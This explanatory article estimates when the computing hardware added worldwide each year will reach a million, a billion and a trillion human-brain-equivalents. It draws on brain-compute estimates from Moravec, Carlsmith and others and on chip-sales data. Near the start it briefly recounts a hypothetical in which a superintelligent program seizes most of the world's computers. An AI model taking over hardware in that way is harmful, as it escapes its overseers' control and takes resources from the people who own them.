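# Human-brain-equivalents of compute added each year to 2060, compared with growth rates in singularity scenarios

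## The question and the arithmetic behind it

A brain-equivalent is the amount of computing hardware whose processing rate matches an estimate of one human brain's. The question is when the hardware added worldwide each year will reach a million, a billion or a trillion brain-equivalents. These dates interest people largely because of singularity scenarios, in which machine intelligence raises economic growth far above its modern rate, in some versions to 30% a year or more. Whether the added hardware would lead to such growth is a separate question.

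Engineers usually measure hardware speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The central estimate used here for the human brain is also 10^15 FLOP/s, though published estimates range from about 3 × 10^13 to 10^25. At the central value, one H100 therefore counts as one brain-equivalent of compute, which does not mean that an H100 is a mind.

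### Why count computers in brains

Katja Grace's *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (2016) starts from a story in which a superintelligent program seizes most of the world's computers to run its own software. How frightening that is depends on how much thinking the computers could support, and in 2016 nobody could say how efficiently hardware could produce general intelligence. Grace used the brain as a reference point because it shows that at least its own level of efficiency is possible, and she thought some routes to AI, especially brain emulation, might be about as efficient. At 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, the median of the estimates she used, all the world's computers equalled roughly a hundred or a thousand extra brains. Her most generous assumptions gave fewer than a hundred million, or about 1% of the world's population.

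Ray Kurzweil had used the same unit for a different purpose in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its appendix, posted online as *SingularityisNear Appendix*, puts one brain at 10^16 calculations per second and the human race, at ten billion brains, at 10^26. Kurzweil then dated the years in which $1,000 would buy each amount: around 2023 for a brain and around 2049 for the human race. These are dates for price-performance, meaning the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. A count of the world's additions needs a second number, the amount people spend:

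FLOP/s added in a year = spending on hardware in that year × price-performance

Price-performance has moved a long way. AI Impacts (2016), the forecasting project that also published Grace's essay, took the cheapest hardware of 2015 to cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, which works out at $3 million for a brain-equivalent at the central value. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, prices an H100 at $25,000 and Nvidia's later B300 at $43,000. The B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so a brain-equivalent of B300 costs about $17,000. (The comparison with 2015 flatters the new chips somewhat, because their ratings assume lower numerical precision. It also leaves out servers and buildings.)

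The spending term can be judged against gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year, which is now well over $100 trillion. AI Impacts used this comparison to reject as implausible the researcher Vipul Naik's estimate that the world's computing capacity in 2014 was 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. At the prices of the time, and with each machine used for three years, maintaining even the low end of that range would have cost about $10 trillion a year, some 13% of gross world product. At the B300's price, chips providing 10^22 FLOP/s would cost roughly $170 billion.

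A count of brain-equivalents is not a count of minds. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sachin Sharma, 2026) estimates how many human brains' worth of computing a civilisation's energy could support. Sharma calls the unit a rough yardstick and says any particular count should be trusted only to within a factor of ten. He also points out that most data-centre computing, such as serving video and processing payments, is not something anyone would recognise as cognition.

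### Three readings of "added"

"When will a billion brain-equivalents be added?" can mean at least three things.

- **Annual addition.** The hardware that the world brings into use in a single year reaches a billion brain-equivalents, before anyone subtracts the old machines that drop out.
- **Installed stock.** All the hardware in working order at some date reaches a billion.
- **Next block.** Someone starts a counter at zero today, and the counter reaches a billion.

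The annual addition is the default reading here because the question is about what each year adds. It is also the strictest of the three readings when hardware is growing. If a billion brain-equivalents are added in a year, the total stock at the end of that year is more than a billion, provided the new machines last until then.

### The dating formula

If additions grow at a steady rate, one line gives the date at which they reach a threshold:

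t = t0 + ln(N × B / C0) / ln(1 + g)

Here t0 is the base year, C0 is the FLOP/s added in that year, N is the threshold in brain-equivalents per year, B is the FLOP/s of one brain, and ln is the natural logarithm. The yearly growth of additions, g, is written as a fraction, so 0.25 means 25% and 1 means a doubling every year. With compound growth, the addition n years after the base year is C0 × (1 + g)^n. Setting this equal to N × B and solving for n gives the second term of the formula.

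This example uses a base year of 2025 and a C0 of 10^22 FLOP/s, a round figure close to the total of Epoch AI's sales estimates for the first nine months of that year. B is 10^15, N is a billion and g is 1, so additions double each year. N × B is then 10^24, a hundred times C0. Dividing the natural logarithm of 100 (4.61) by that of 2 (0.693) puts the threshold 6.6 years after the base year, at about 2031.6. In whole years, additions grow from 10 million brain-equivalents in 2025 to 640 million in 2031 and first exceed a billion in 2032, at 1.28 billion. With N set to a million, the same inputs give a negative number of years because additions passed a million before 2025.

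A million, a billion and a trillion stand a factor of 1,000 apart, and 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024). Subtract the formula for one threshold from the formula for the next, and B and C0 both cancel:

years between thresholds = ln(1,000) / ln(1 + g)

The spacing of the dates depends only on the growth rate. At 25% a year, each step takes 31 years. At 41%, which is a doubling every two years, it takes 20, and at 100% it takes 10. If the brain does a hundred times more processing than the central value, all three dates move later by the same number of years.

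These calculations assume that g is constant, but it has varied. According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly 6-fold growth in 2023. When growth varies, the product of the yearly growth factors replaces (1 + g)^n, and the threshold date is the year in which that product reaches N × B / C0. The time between two thresholds then depends on the growth between them, so a slowdown after the billion threshold delays the trillion threshold but not the billion.

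### From yearly additions to the installed stock

Suppose that additions have grown at a steady rate for a long time and that no machine ever retires. If this year's addition is A, last year's was A / (1 + g), the year before's was A / (1 + g)^2, and so on back. The sum of the series is the stock at the end of the year:

stock = A × (1 + g) / g

At 100% growth the stock is twice the latest addition, and at 25% it is five times. Real chips wear out or stop being worth their electricity. If each one lasts L years and then drops out, only the last L terms of the series remain:

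stock = A × (1 + g) / g × (1 − (1 + g)^−L)

AI Impacts estimated the 2015 stock of compute by assuming that hardware lasts three years and multiplying one year's purchases by three. This is correct only when purchases are flat. AI Impacts noted that faster growth brings the total closer to the latest year's purchases. The multiplier falls to 2.4 at 25% annual growth and to 1.75 at 100%.

The table applies these formulas to four growth rates. Its figures are arithmetic, not data, though the last row matches the recent pace of AI chip sales.

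| Yearly growth of additions | Doubling time (years) | Years per factor of 10 | Years per factor of 1,000 | Stock ÷ addition, no retirement | Stock ÷ addition, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 31 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 41% | 2.0 | 6.7 | 20 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 150% | 0.76 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Chip retirement has a large effect on the top row and almost none on the bottom one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database can therefore leave retirements out of its totals. According to its documentation, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. The formula gives a share of 84% at 150% growth but only 36% at 25% growth, so projections of slower growth for the 2040s need an assumption about how long chips last.

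Steady growth also implies that the stock of compute and the additions to it grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of total AI compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth of additions. The match is worse for the capacity to run AI agents, a measure that also includes memory and data transfer. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much as those sold in the same quarter a year earlier, according to an account on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A stock that grows faster than its additions is a sign that growth is slowing, and in that case the steady-state formula gives an inaccurate estimate of the stock.

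The growth rate also affects how much the choice of reading moves the date. In the worked example, where additions double yearly, the stock passes a billion in 2031, one year before the annual addition does. A counter started at the beginning of 2026 would also pass a billion in 2031. If additions grew at a steady 25% instead, the stock would lead the annual addition by about seven years without retirement, and by four if compute is retired after three years. For small thresholds, though, the next-block reading can give a wait measured in days. In a year that adds 20 million brain-equivalents, a further million takes about 18 days.

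### Human yardsticks

Sharma uses a world population of 8.1 billion. The population grows by roughly 70 million a year, with about 130 million births and 60 million deaths, and the world's labour force is about 3.7 billion. These figures are rounded, but the thresholds are so far apart that more precise ones would make no difference.

A million brain-equivalents a year is equal to about five days of human population growth. A billion a year is about fourteen times the yearly increase in people and more than a quarter of the labour force. A trillion a year is over 120 times the number of people alive. The annual addition does not subtract retired hardware, so it is most comparable to births, while the installed stock is more comparable to population or the labour force. Even then, the comparison with labour is loose. A computer can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time worker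 works perhaps 2,000, but most hardware runs well below its rated speed in practice.

### What the answer needs

Four inputs decide the dates, and they do not act in the same way.

A tenfold higher brain estimate, B, delays every date by 10.3 years at 25% annual growth and by 3.3 years at 100%. Sharma gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so at 25% growth the high end puts each date about two decades later than the low end.

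The hardware count, C0, shifts the dates through the same ratio, but its plausible errors are smaller. It depends on whether all computers or only AI chips are counted, and at which numerical precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about twice its 16-bit speed. A factor of two moves the dates by one year at 100% growth and by three at 25%. The count also depends on whether it includes chips that have been sold but are not yet running. With a delay of one quarter between sale and operation, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold. If that delay stays constant, it moves every date by three months.

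The growth path, g, is in the denominator and determines both the dates and the spacing between them. It is also the input that nobody can look up, because it concerns future years. Grace drew most of her lines at 25% a year and one at 86%, a rate she did not expect to last, and told readers not to trust hardware projections fifty years out. A 1,000-fold increase takes 31 years at 25% and 11 years at 86%.

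The last input is software. More efficient programs do the same work with less computation, so a software-adjusted count multiplies the brain-equivalents by the efficiency gain. If that gain compounds at a yearly rate h, the denominator of the dating formula becomes ln(1 + g) + ln(1 + h). With hardware additions and software efficiency both growing at 41% a year, the adjusted count rises from a billion to a trillion in 10 years instead of 20, but it no longer measures hardware alone.

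## Estimates of the human brain's computing power

A brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for it is a translation from biology into computer terms. Some researchers estimate how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does, while others estimate how fast it must be to simulate the brain's machinery at a chosen level of detail. Simulation usually needs far more computing power because the computer must track processes that may not affect what the brain can do. Much of the spread in published figures comes from mixing these two kinds of estimate.

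### Scaling up from the eye

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
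- The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14.

Moravec counted instructions rather than FLOP, but most writers treat the two as equal at this level of precision. By his estimate, one H100 has the computing power of ten human brains.

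Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

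The most thorough review of such methods is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He calls Moravec's approach the functional method, which takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up from there. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, notes that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output signals more fully use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The scaling factor is also uncertain, ranging from 10^3 to 10^6 depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up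 Moravec's retina estimate therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, while scaling up the neural network estimates gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that interprets signals from the eye. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses 10^9 FLOP to classify one picture. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace would take the network 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guessed what share of the brain does comparable work, and how much more compute the network would need to match human performance. His middle guesses were 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and a factor of 100. Multiplying 10^10 by 100 and dividing by those shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His most demanding guesses give 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up" and gives the results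 little weight.

### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's own signals. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The spike travels to the neuron's synapses, the junctions where it influences other neurons. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

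| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

The low and high columns are Carlsmith's estimates. The middle column is the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is 10^15, the central value used here.

The synapse count comes from about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The firing rate affects the estimate more, because older estimates often used around 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith relies on the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who estimated from the brain's energy use that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second. Lennie found that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings suggest higher rates, but they may miss neurons that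 rarely fire. If the true average is nearer 10 spikes a second, the high end of the range rises to 10^18.

The argument for one FLOP per spike is that a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover complications. For example, voltage changes at a synapse unfold over milliseconds, and one engineer allots 40 FLOP to that alone.

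Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which over 10^11 neurons again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of that range covers the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a detailed model of the currents through a neuron's membrane that he expects many specialists to consider unnecessary. Adding the two estimates at most doubles the total, a small change in a range that spans a factor of 10,000. Learning is harder to estimate, but he thinks it fits in the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow.

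This range could be too low or too high. One neural network that imitates a single neuron in fine detail uses so much computing that, at that rate, the whole brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. But less might be enough, because many neurons may be redundant and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch as an engineer might. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%.

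Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations a second is of the same kind. According to Carlsmith, it starts with 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections. A neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to reset, so each connection could carry 200 signals a second, for a total of about 10^16. This assumes the maximum rate, which is hundreds of times the average that Lennie's energy budget allows. Kurzweil then assumed 1,000 calculations per signal, so a detailed simulation would need 10^19 calculations a second. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he considered 10^16 sufficient to reproduce what each brain region does, since models of whole regions need much less computation than their components would suggest. His estimates based on hearing and the cerebellum were lower, at 10^14 and 10^15 respectively.

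A recent high estimate also depends on the maximum firing rate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) rates the human brain at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The calculation assigns each neuron 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike and lets it fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, as fast as its recovery time permits. With Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spike a second instead, the same formula gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15. (A different method in the same paper, based on storage capacity, gives 6.24 × 10^18.)

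### Simulating the brain in more detail

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked what it would take to copy a particular brain into a computer. They list eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be simulated. For most levels, they estimate the computing power needed by multiplying the number of elements to simulate by the FLOP per update and the number of updates per second.

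| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | 10^13 connections between groups | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking network | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical state of 10^15 compartments | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | Chemical concentrations as well | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

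In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees expected emulation to require a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith warns that attendees of such a workshop are not a random sample.

He also noticed that the spiking-network figure does not match its inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOP per second. This simulation has about three times as many synapses as the middle column of the mechanistic table and the same 10 FLOP. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from updating every synapse 1,000 times a second whether or not a spike arrives, when on average one arrives every three seconds.

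These levels help to explain why the median that Grace used, which also appears in AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, is as high as 10^18. AI Impacts' separate collection of brain estimates, *Brain performance in FLOPS*, begins with 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25, the figures for the three emulation levels that the workshop's participants found most plausible. It also reproduces the roadmap's table of earlier estimates. Its range, which once ended at 10^25, has since been widened and now runs from 10^12 to 10^28. The median of such a list depends on which estimates the compiler includes. For the eleven entries in the roadmap's table that give a processing rate, the median is only about 2 × 10^16, taking the middle of each range.

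AI Impacts did not review the entries in the collection and says that some do not look credible. One entry, based on the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, is 1.2 × 10^18 but should be 1.2 × 10^21, because it uses the computation needed to simulate a millisecond as the figure for a second. For an estimate based on microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, the roadmap's table gives 10^28, while Carlsmith gives 10^21.

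AI Impacts' median is a thousand times the central value, mainly because it gives weight to simulations that copy the brain's mechanisms. The central value estimates how much computing would be enough to do a brain's work. That makes it the better measure for counting hardware that people hope to use for work, although anyone who expects AI to come from brain emulation has reason to prefer 10^18 or more.

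Research since 2025 has not settled how much computing power the brain has. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, after noting that neurons are noisy and sensitive to exact timing and chemistry. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the brain at 10^18 in a table of chips and supercomputers.

### Physical limits and communication

Carlsmith's limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to calculate an upper bound on its computing power. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erased at least one bit, an ideal computer using the same power could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If each FLOP erased 8 bits, the limit would be about 10^21 FLOP/s.

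The argument for this ceiling is not conclusive, because the brain's operations need not resemble FLOP and, in theory, a machine can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Still, several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain needs far less compute than the ceiling, and the argument is strong evidence against the 10^25 at the top of AI Impacts' original range.

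His communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes a unit for this, traversed edges per second. Engineers use it to test supercomputers: the machine searches a large random network of points and links, and the score is the number of links it follows each second. The brain cannot take the test, but a spike crossing a synapse is a similar event, which gives

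TEPS = synapses × spikes per synapse per second

With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and neurons that fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, the brain performs the equivalent of 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can search a network by following its connections. The Sequoia supercomputer reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS in 2014, near the bottom of that range. The comparison assumes that a spike carries about as much information as following one connection in the search. It also doesn't account for each neuron having thousands of connections, while each node in the test network has about 32.

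To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers and found that they performed roughly 500 to 600 FLOP for every link traversed. If brains had the same ratio, they would run at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This estimate starts from the same spike count as the mechanistic method, so it isn't independent evidence, and it multiplies that count by about 500 instead of 1 to 100. The 500 comes from supercomputers, whose designers had favoured arithmetic over moving data, so the conversion probably overestimates the brain's computing power. The test was created because of that imbalance. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, instead judged that the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

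### Memory and bandwidth

A computer with enough FLOP/s to match the brain must also be able to store the necessary data and fetch it in time. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing that much data would take 1,250 H100s, though a tenth of one could do the arithmetic Moravec estimated. Storing the spiking network's 8,000 terabytes would take 100,000 H100s.

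The bandwidth needed to simulate a brain depends on how the program is written. The roadmap cites an estimate of 256,000 terabytes a second for a simulation that updates every synapse 100 times a second. An H100 reads its memory at about 3 terabytes a second, so this simulation would need about 80,000 chips. A program that read a synapse only when a spike arrived would read 10^13 to 10^15 bytes a second, at one byte per synapse read, and would need about 3 to 300 chips.

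The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran into the memory limit in 2005, when he simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. He could not store the connections, so his program regenerated them as needed, and simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) finds that storage and the links between chips can still keep processors from reaching their rated speed. It estimates that a moderately detailed human emulation would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, xAI's giant data centre.

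These memory requirements assume that every synapse is stored. A program that did the same work with fewer stored numbers would need less memory, but nobody knows how much less, so the count of brain-equivalents leaves memory out. A brain-equivalent, set here at one H100, therefore measures only arithmetic speed. One H100 doesn't have enough memory to hold even Moravec's compact version of a brain.

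### Does matching FLOP/s mean matching ability?

The main objection to measuring compute in human-brain-equivalents is that hardware can't do what a brain does without the right software. For example, the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, and according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, modern chips could emulate it. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, because too little was known about how the neurons work.

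AI systems also need compute for training. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took a billion times as much. A world with enough hardware to run a capable program may therefore not have enough to create it.

Estimates of the brain's computing power also depend on the kind of work. Moravec put a person's ability to do general calculations at less than one instruction per second. ZME Science reports a review by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, who found that deliberate human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second. Hardware that performs 10^15 FLOP/s does not amount to a person's abilities, just as a pocket calculator's faster arithmetic does not mean it can outthink a person.

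If the brain-equivalent is used only as a unit of compute, the projected dates don't depend on whether 10^15 FLOP/s can support human-level thought. Even if someone proved that it could not, the world would still add 10^24 FLOP/s in the same year as before. The H100 would serve equally well as a unit, since its computing power matches the central estimate for the brain. Calling the unit a brain adds information only if hardware with that much computing power could do a brain's work. The evidence for this is Carlsmith's judgment that it is "more likely than not", with the software left as an open problem. Inferring economic growth from the count requires this stronger claim.

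Carlsmith himself does not say that 10^15 FLOP/s is equivalent to a brain. He compares the problem to building a bridge. Someone who studies an old steel bridge might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough to build another bridge, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge equals, and a cleverer design might need fewer than that.

### From powers of ten to years

A hundredfold change in the brain estimate moves every date by ln(100) / ln(1 + g) years, according to the dating formula. That is 21 years if additions grow 25% a year, 14 years at 40% and 5 years at 150%. The table shows how many years other estimates shift the dates, relative to an estimate of 10^15. Negative numbers mean earlier dates.

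| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Supported by | 25% growth | 40% growth | 150% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith's low end | −21 | −14 | −5 |
| 10^14 | Moravec | −10 | −7 | −2.5 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil | +10 | +7 | +2.5 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith's high end | +21 | +14 | +5 |
| 10^18 | AI Impacts' median | +31 | +21 | +7.5 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith's "unlikely" line | +62 | +41 | +15 |
| 10^25 | Metabolome emulation | +103 | +68 | +25 |

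Sandberg and Bostrom played down the uncertainty in their figures because, on the hardware trends they used, a tenfold error shifted the projected date by only about five years, which corresponds to growth of 58% a year. At slower growth, the same error shifts the date further. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) used the same kind of formula to estimate when hardware as fast as a brain would cost no more than a human worker. With price-performance growing as slowly as 16% a year, the estimates ranged from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. About 23 of those 55 years came from a 33-fold range in the brain estimate, and the rest from uncertainty about hardware prices.

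When the growth rate changes over time, a lower estimate of the brain's computing power can shift the date of a milestone by a different amount than a higher one. Suppose that additions grow at 150% a year until they reach a billion brain-equivalents at the central estimate, and at 25% a year from then on. They would have reached a billion 5 years earlier if the brain needs only 10^13 FLOP/s, but would reach it 21 years later if the brain needs 10^17.

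## Counts of the world's computing hardware

There are two main ways to count the world's computing hardware. An inventory multiplies the number of devices of each kind by their speed and adds up the results. The spending method divides total spending on hardware by the price per unit of speed. The best-known inventory of all computers ends in 2007, and the best current counts come from sales of AI chips.

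### An inventory of devices

In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, Hilbert and López (2012) used about 300 sources to estimate the speed of the world's computers from 1986 to 2007. They split the hardware into two groups. General-purpose computers include PCs, servers, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers do one job inside another machine, such as the microcontroller in a microwave oven or the graphics processor that draws the picture on a screen.

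| Year | Instructions per second, both groups | Brain-equivalents at 10^15 | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 0.7 | |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 22 | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1,800 | 87% |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 196,000 | 95% |

The instruction counts come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them by treating each instruction as one FLOP. By this count, all the computers in 1986 together provided less than one brain-equivalent of compute.

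Over the whole period, general-purpose capacity grew 61% a year and application-specific capacity 86%. The general-purpose share therefore fell from 41% to 3%, and from the mid-1990s graphics processors provided most of the total. A count limited to hardware that could run any program is smaller. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) puts general-purpose computers at 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, or 6,400 brain-equivalents.

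In a passage that Mother Jones (2011) reprinted, Hilbert and López put the general-purpose figure in the same ballpark as the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain, 10^17 a second. The general-purpose figure was 64 times as large.

The study's total for 2007 is probably too low. It includes all general-purpose hardware but only three of the many kinds of application-specific chip. Those three were enough to show that application-specific chips were the larger and faster-growing group. The total also measures what the machines could do at full speed, not how much people used them.

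### Spending divided by price

For the end of 2015, AI Impacts started from money instead:

1. The world spent very roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion on hardware that year. The range is wide because market-research firms disagreed.
2. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, the cheapest price available, that money bought 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
3. Multiplying by three, to include machines from the previous two years, gives 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21.
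4. Purchases had probably been growing, and many buyers paid more than the cheapest price. Both suggest less hardware, so AI Impacts cut the low end by a factor of four, to 7.5 × 10^19.
5. Hilbert and López had already found 2 × 10^20 in 2007, and the total is unlikely to have shrunk since. AI Impacts therefore raised the low end to that figure.

The result is 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 200,000 to 1.5 million brain-equivalents at the central value.

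Naik's estimate of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s for early 2014 also built on Hilbert and López's data. If their 2007 total had kept growing at 86% a year, it would have reached about 10^22 by then, the bottom of his range. AI Impacts objected that maintaining even this much hardware would have cost too large a share of gross world product. The objection is strong, because the calculation already uses the lowest price. If machines lasted ten years instead of three, the hardware would still have cost about $3 trillion a year, twice the top of AI Impacts' spending range. Hardware matching Naik's upper figure would have cost 13 times gross world product.

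Rejecting Naik's figures leaves an unexplained slowdown. AI Impacts' range implies that the world's hardware grew by only 0% to 25% a year after 2007, although it had been growing several times faster until then. AI Impacts found this surprising and was unsure of the cause, but suggested that prices might have been falling more slowly or that spending might have dropped. Some of the slowdown may come from comparing an inventory of devices with an estimate based on spending, since the two methods do not count the same devices. AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date and possibly wrong even for 2015, so its range is only a rough guide.

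### From chip sales to H100-equivalents

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of large AI machines, including xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 chips. The researchers compared the dataset's total with chip production and sales, and estimated that it covered only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity.

Epoch AI counts the AI chips that companies sell. For Nvidia, it starts with the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing and subtracts up to 5% for software and cloud services. It uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split the rest among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips sold (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025).

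In the last step, Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s at roughly $43,000 each, for a total of $23 billion. Each B300's peak rate is 2.53 times an H100's, so they count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

Other companies disclose less. Google gets its own AI chips, called TPUs, through the chip designer Broadcom, so the researchers estimate what Google pays Broadcom and divide it by an estimated price per chip. For Huawei, they combine the figures of outside analysts. They based their first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip on the size of two data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic.

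Most of the resulting 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Revisions can be large for a single company. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that new assumptions raised the estimated computing power of Google's chips by 36% in January 2026. Two months later, Epoch cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed volumes. That cut lowered the estimated world total by only about 4%, because a Trainium2 is slower than an H100.

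The estimates for Nvidia, which matter most, can be compared with the company's own figures. Nvidia has disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. Epoch's estimates add up to 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. Using Nvidia's round numbers instead would raise the world total by about 5%.

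### Additions by quarter

The table totals Epoch AI's sales data as of late January 2026. That version included only about a month of Nvidia's sales for the last quarter of 2025, so the figure for that quarter comes from later data on spending and prices.

| Millions of H100-equivalents sold | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 1.90 | 5.3 |
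| 2025 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.89 | 4.4 | about 14 |

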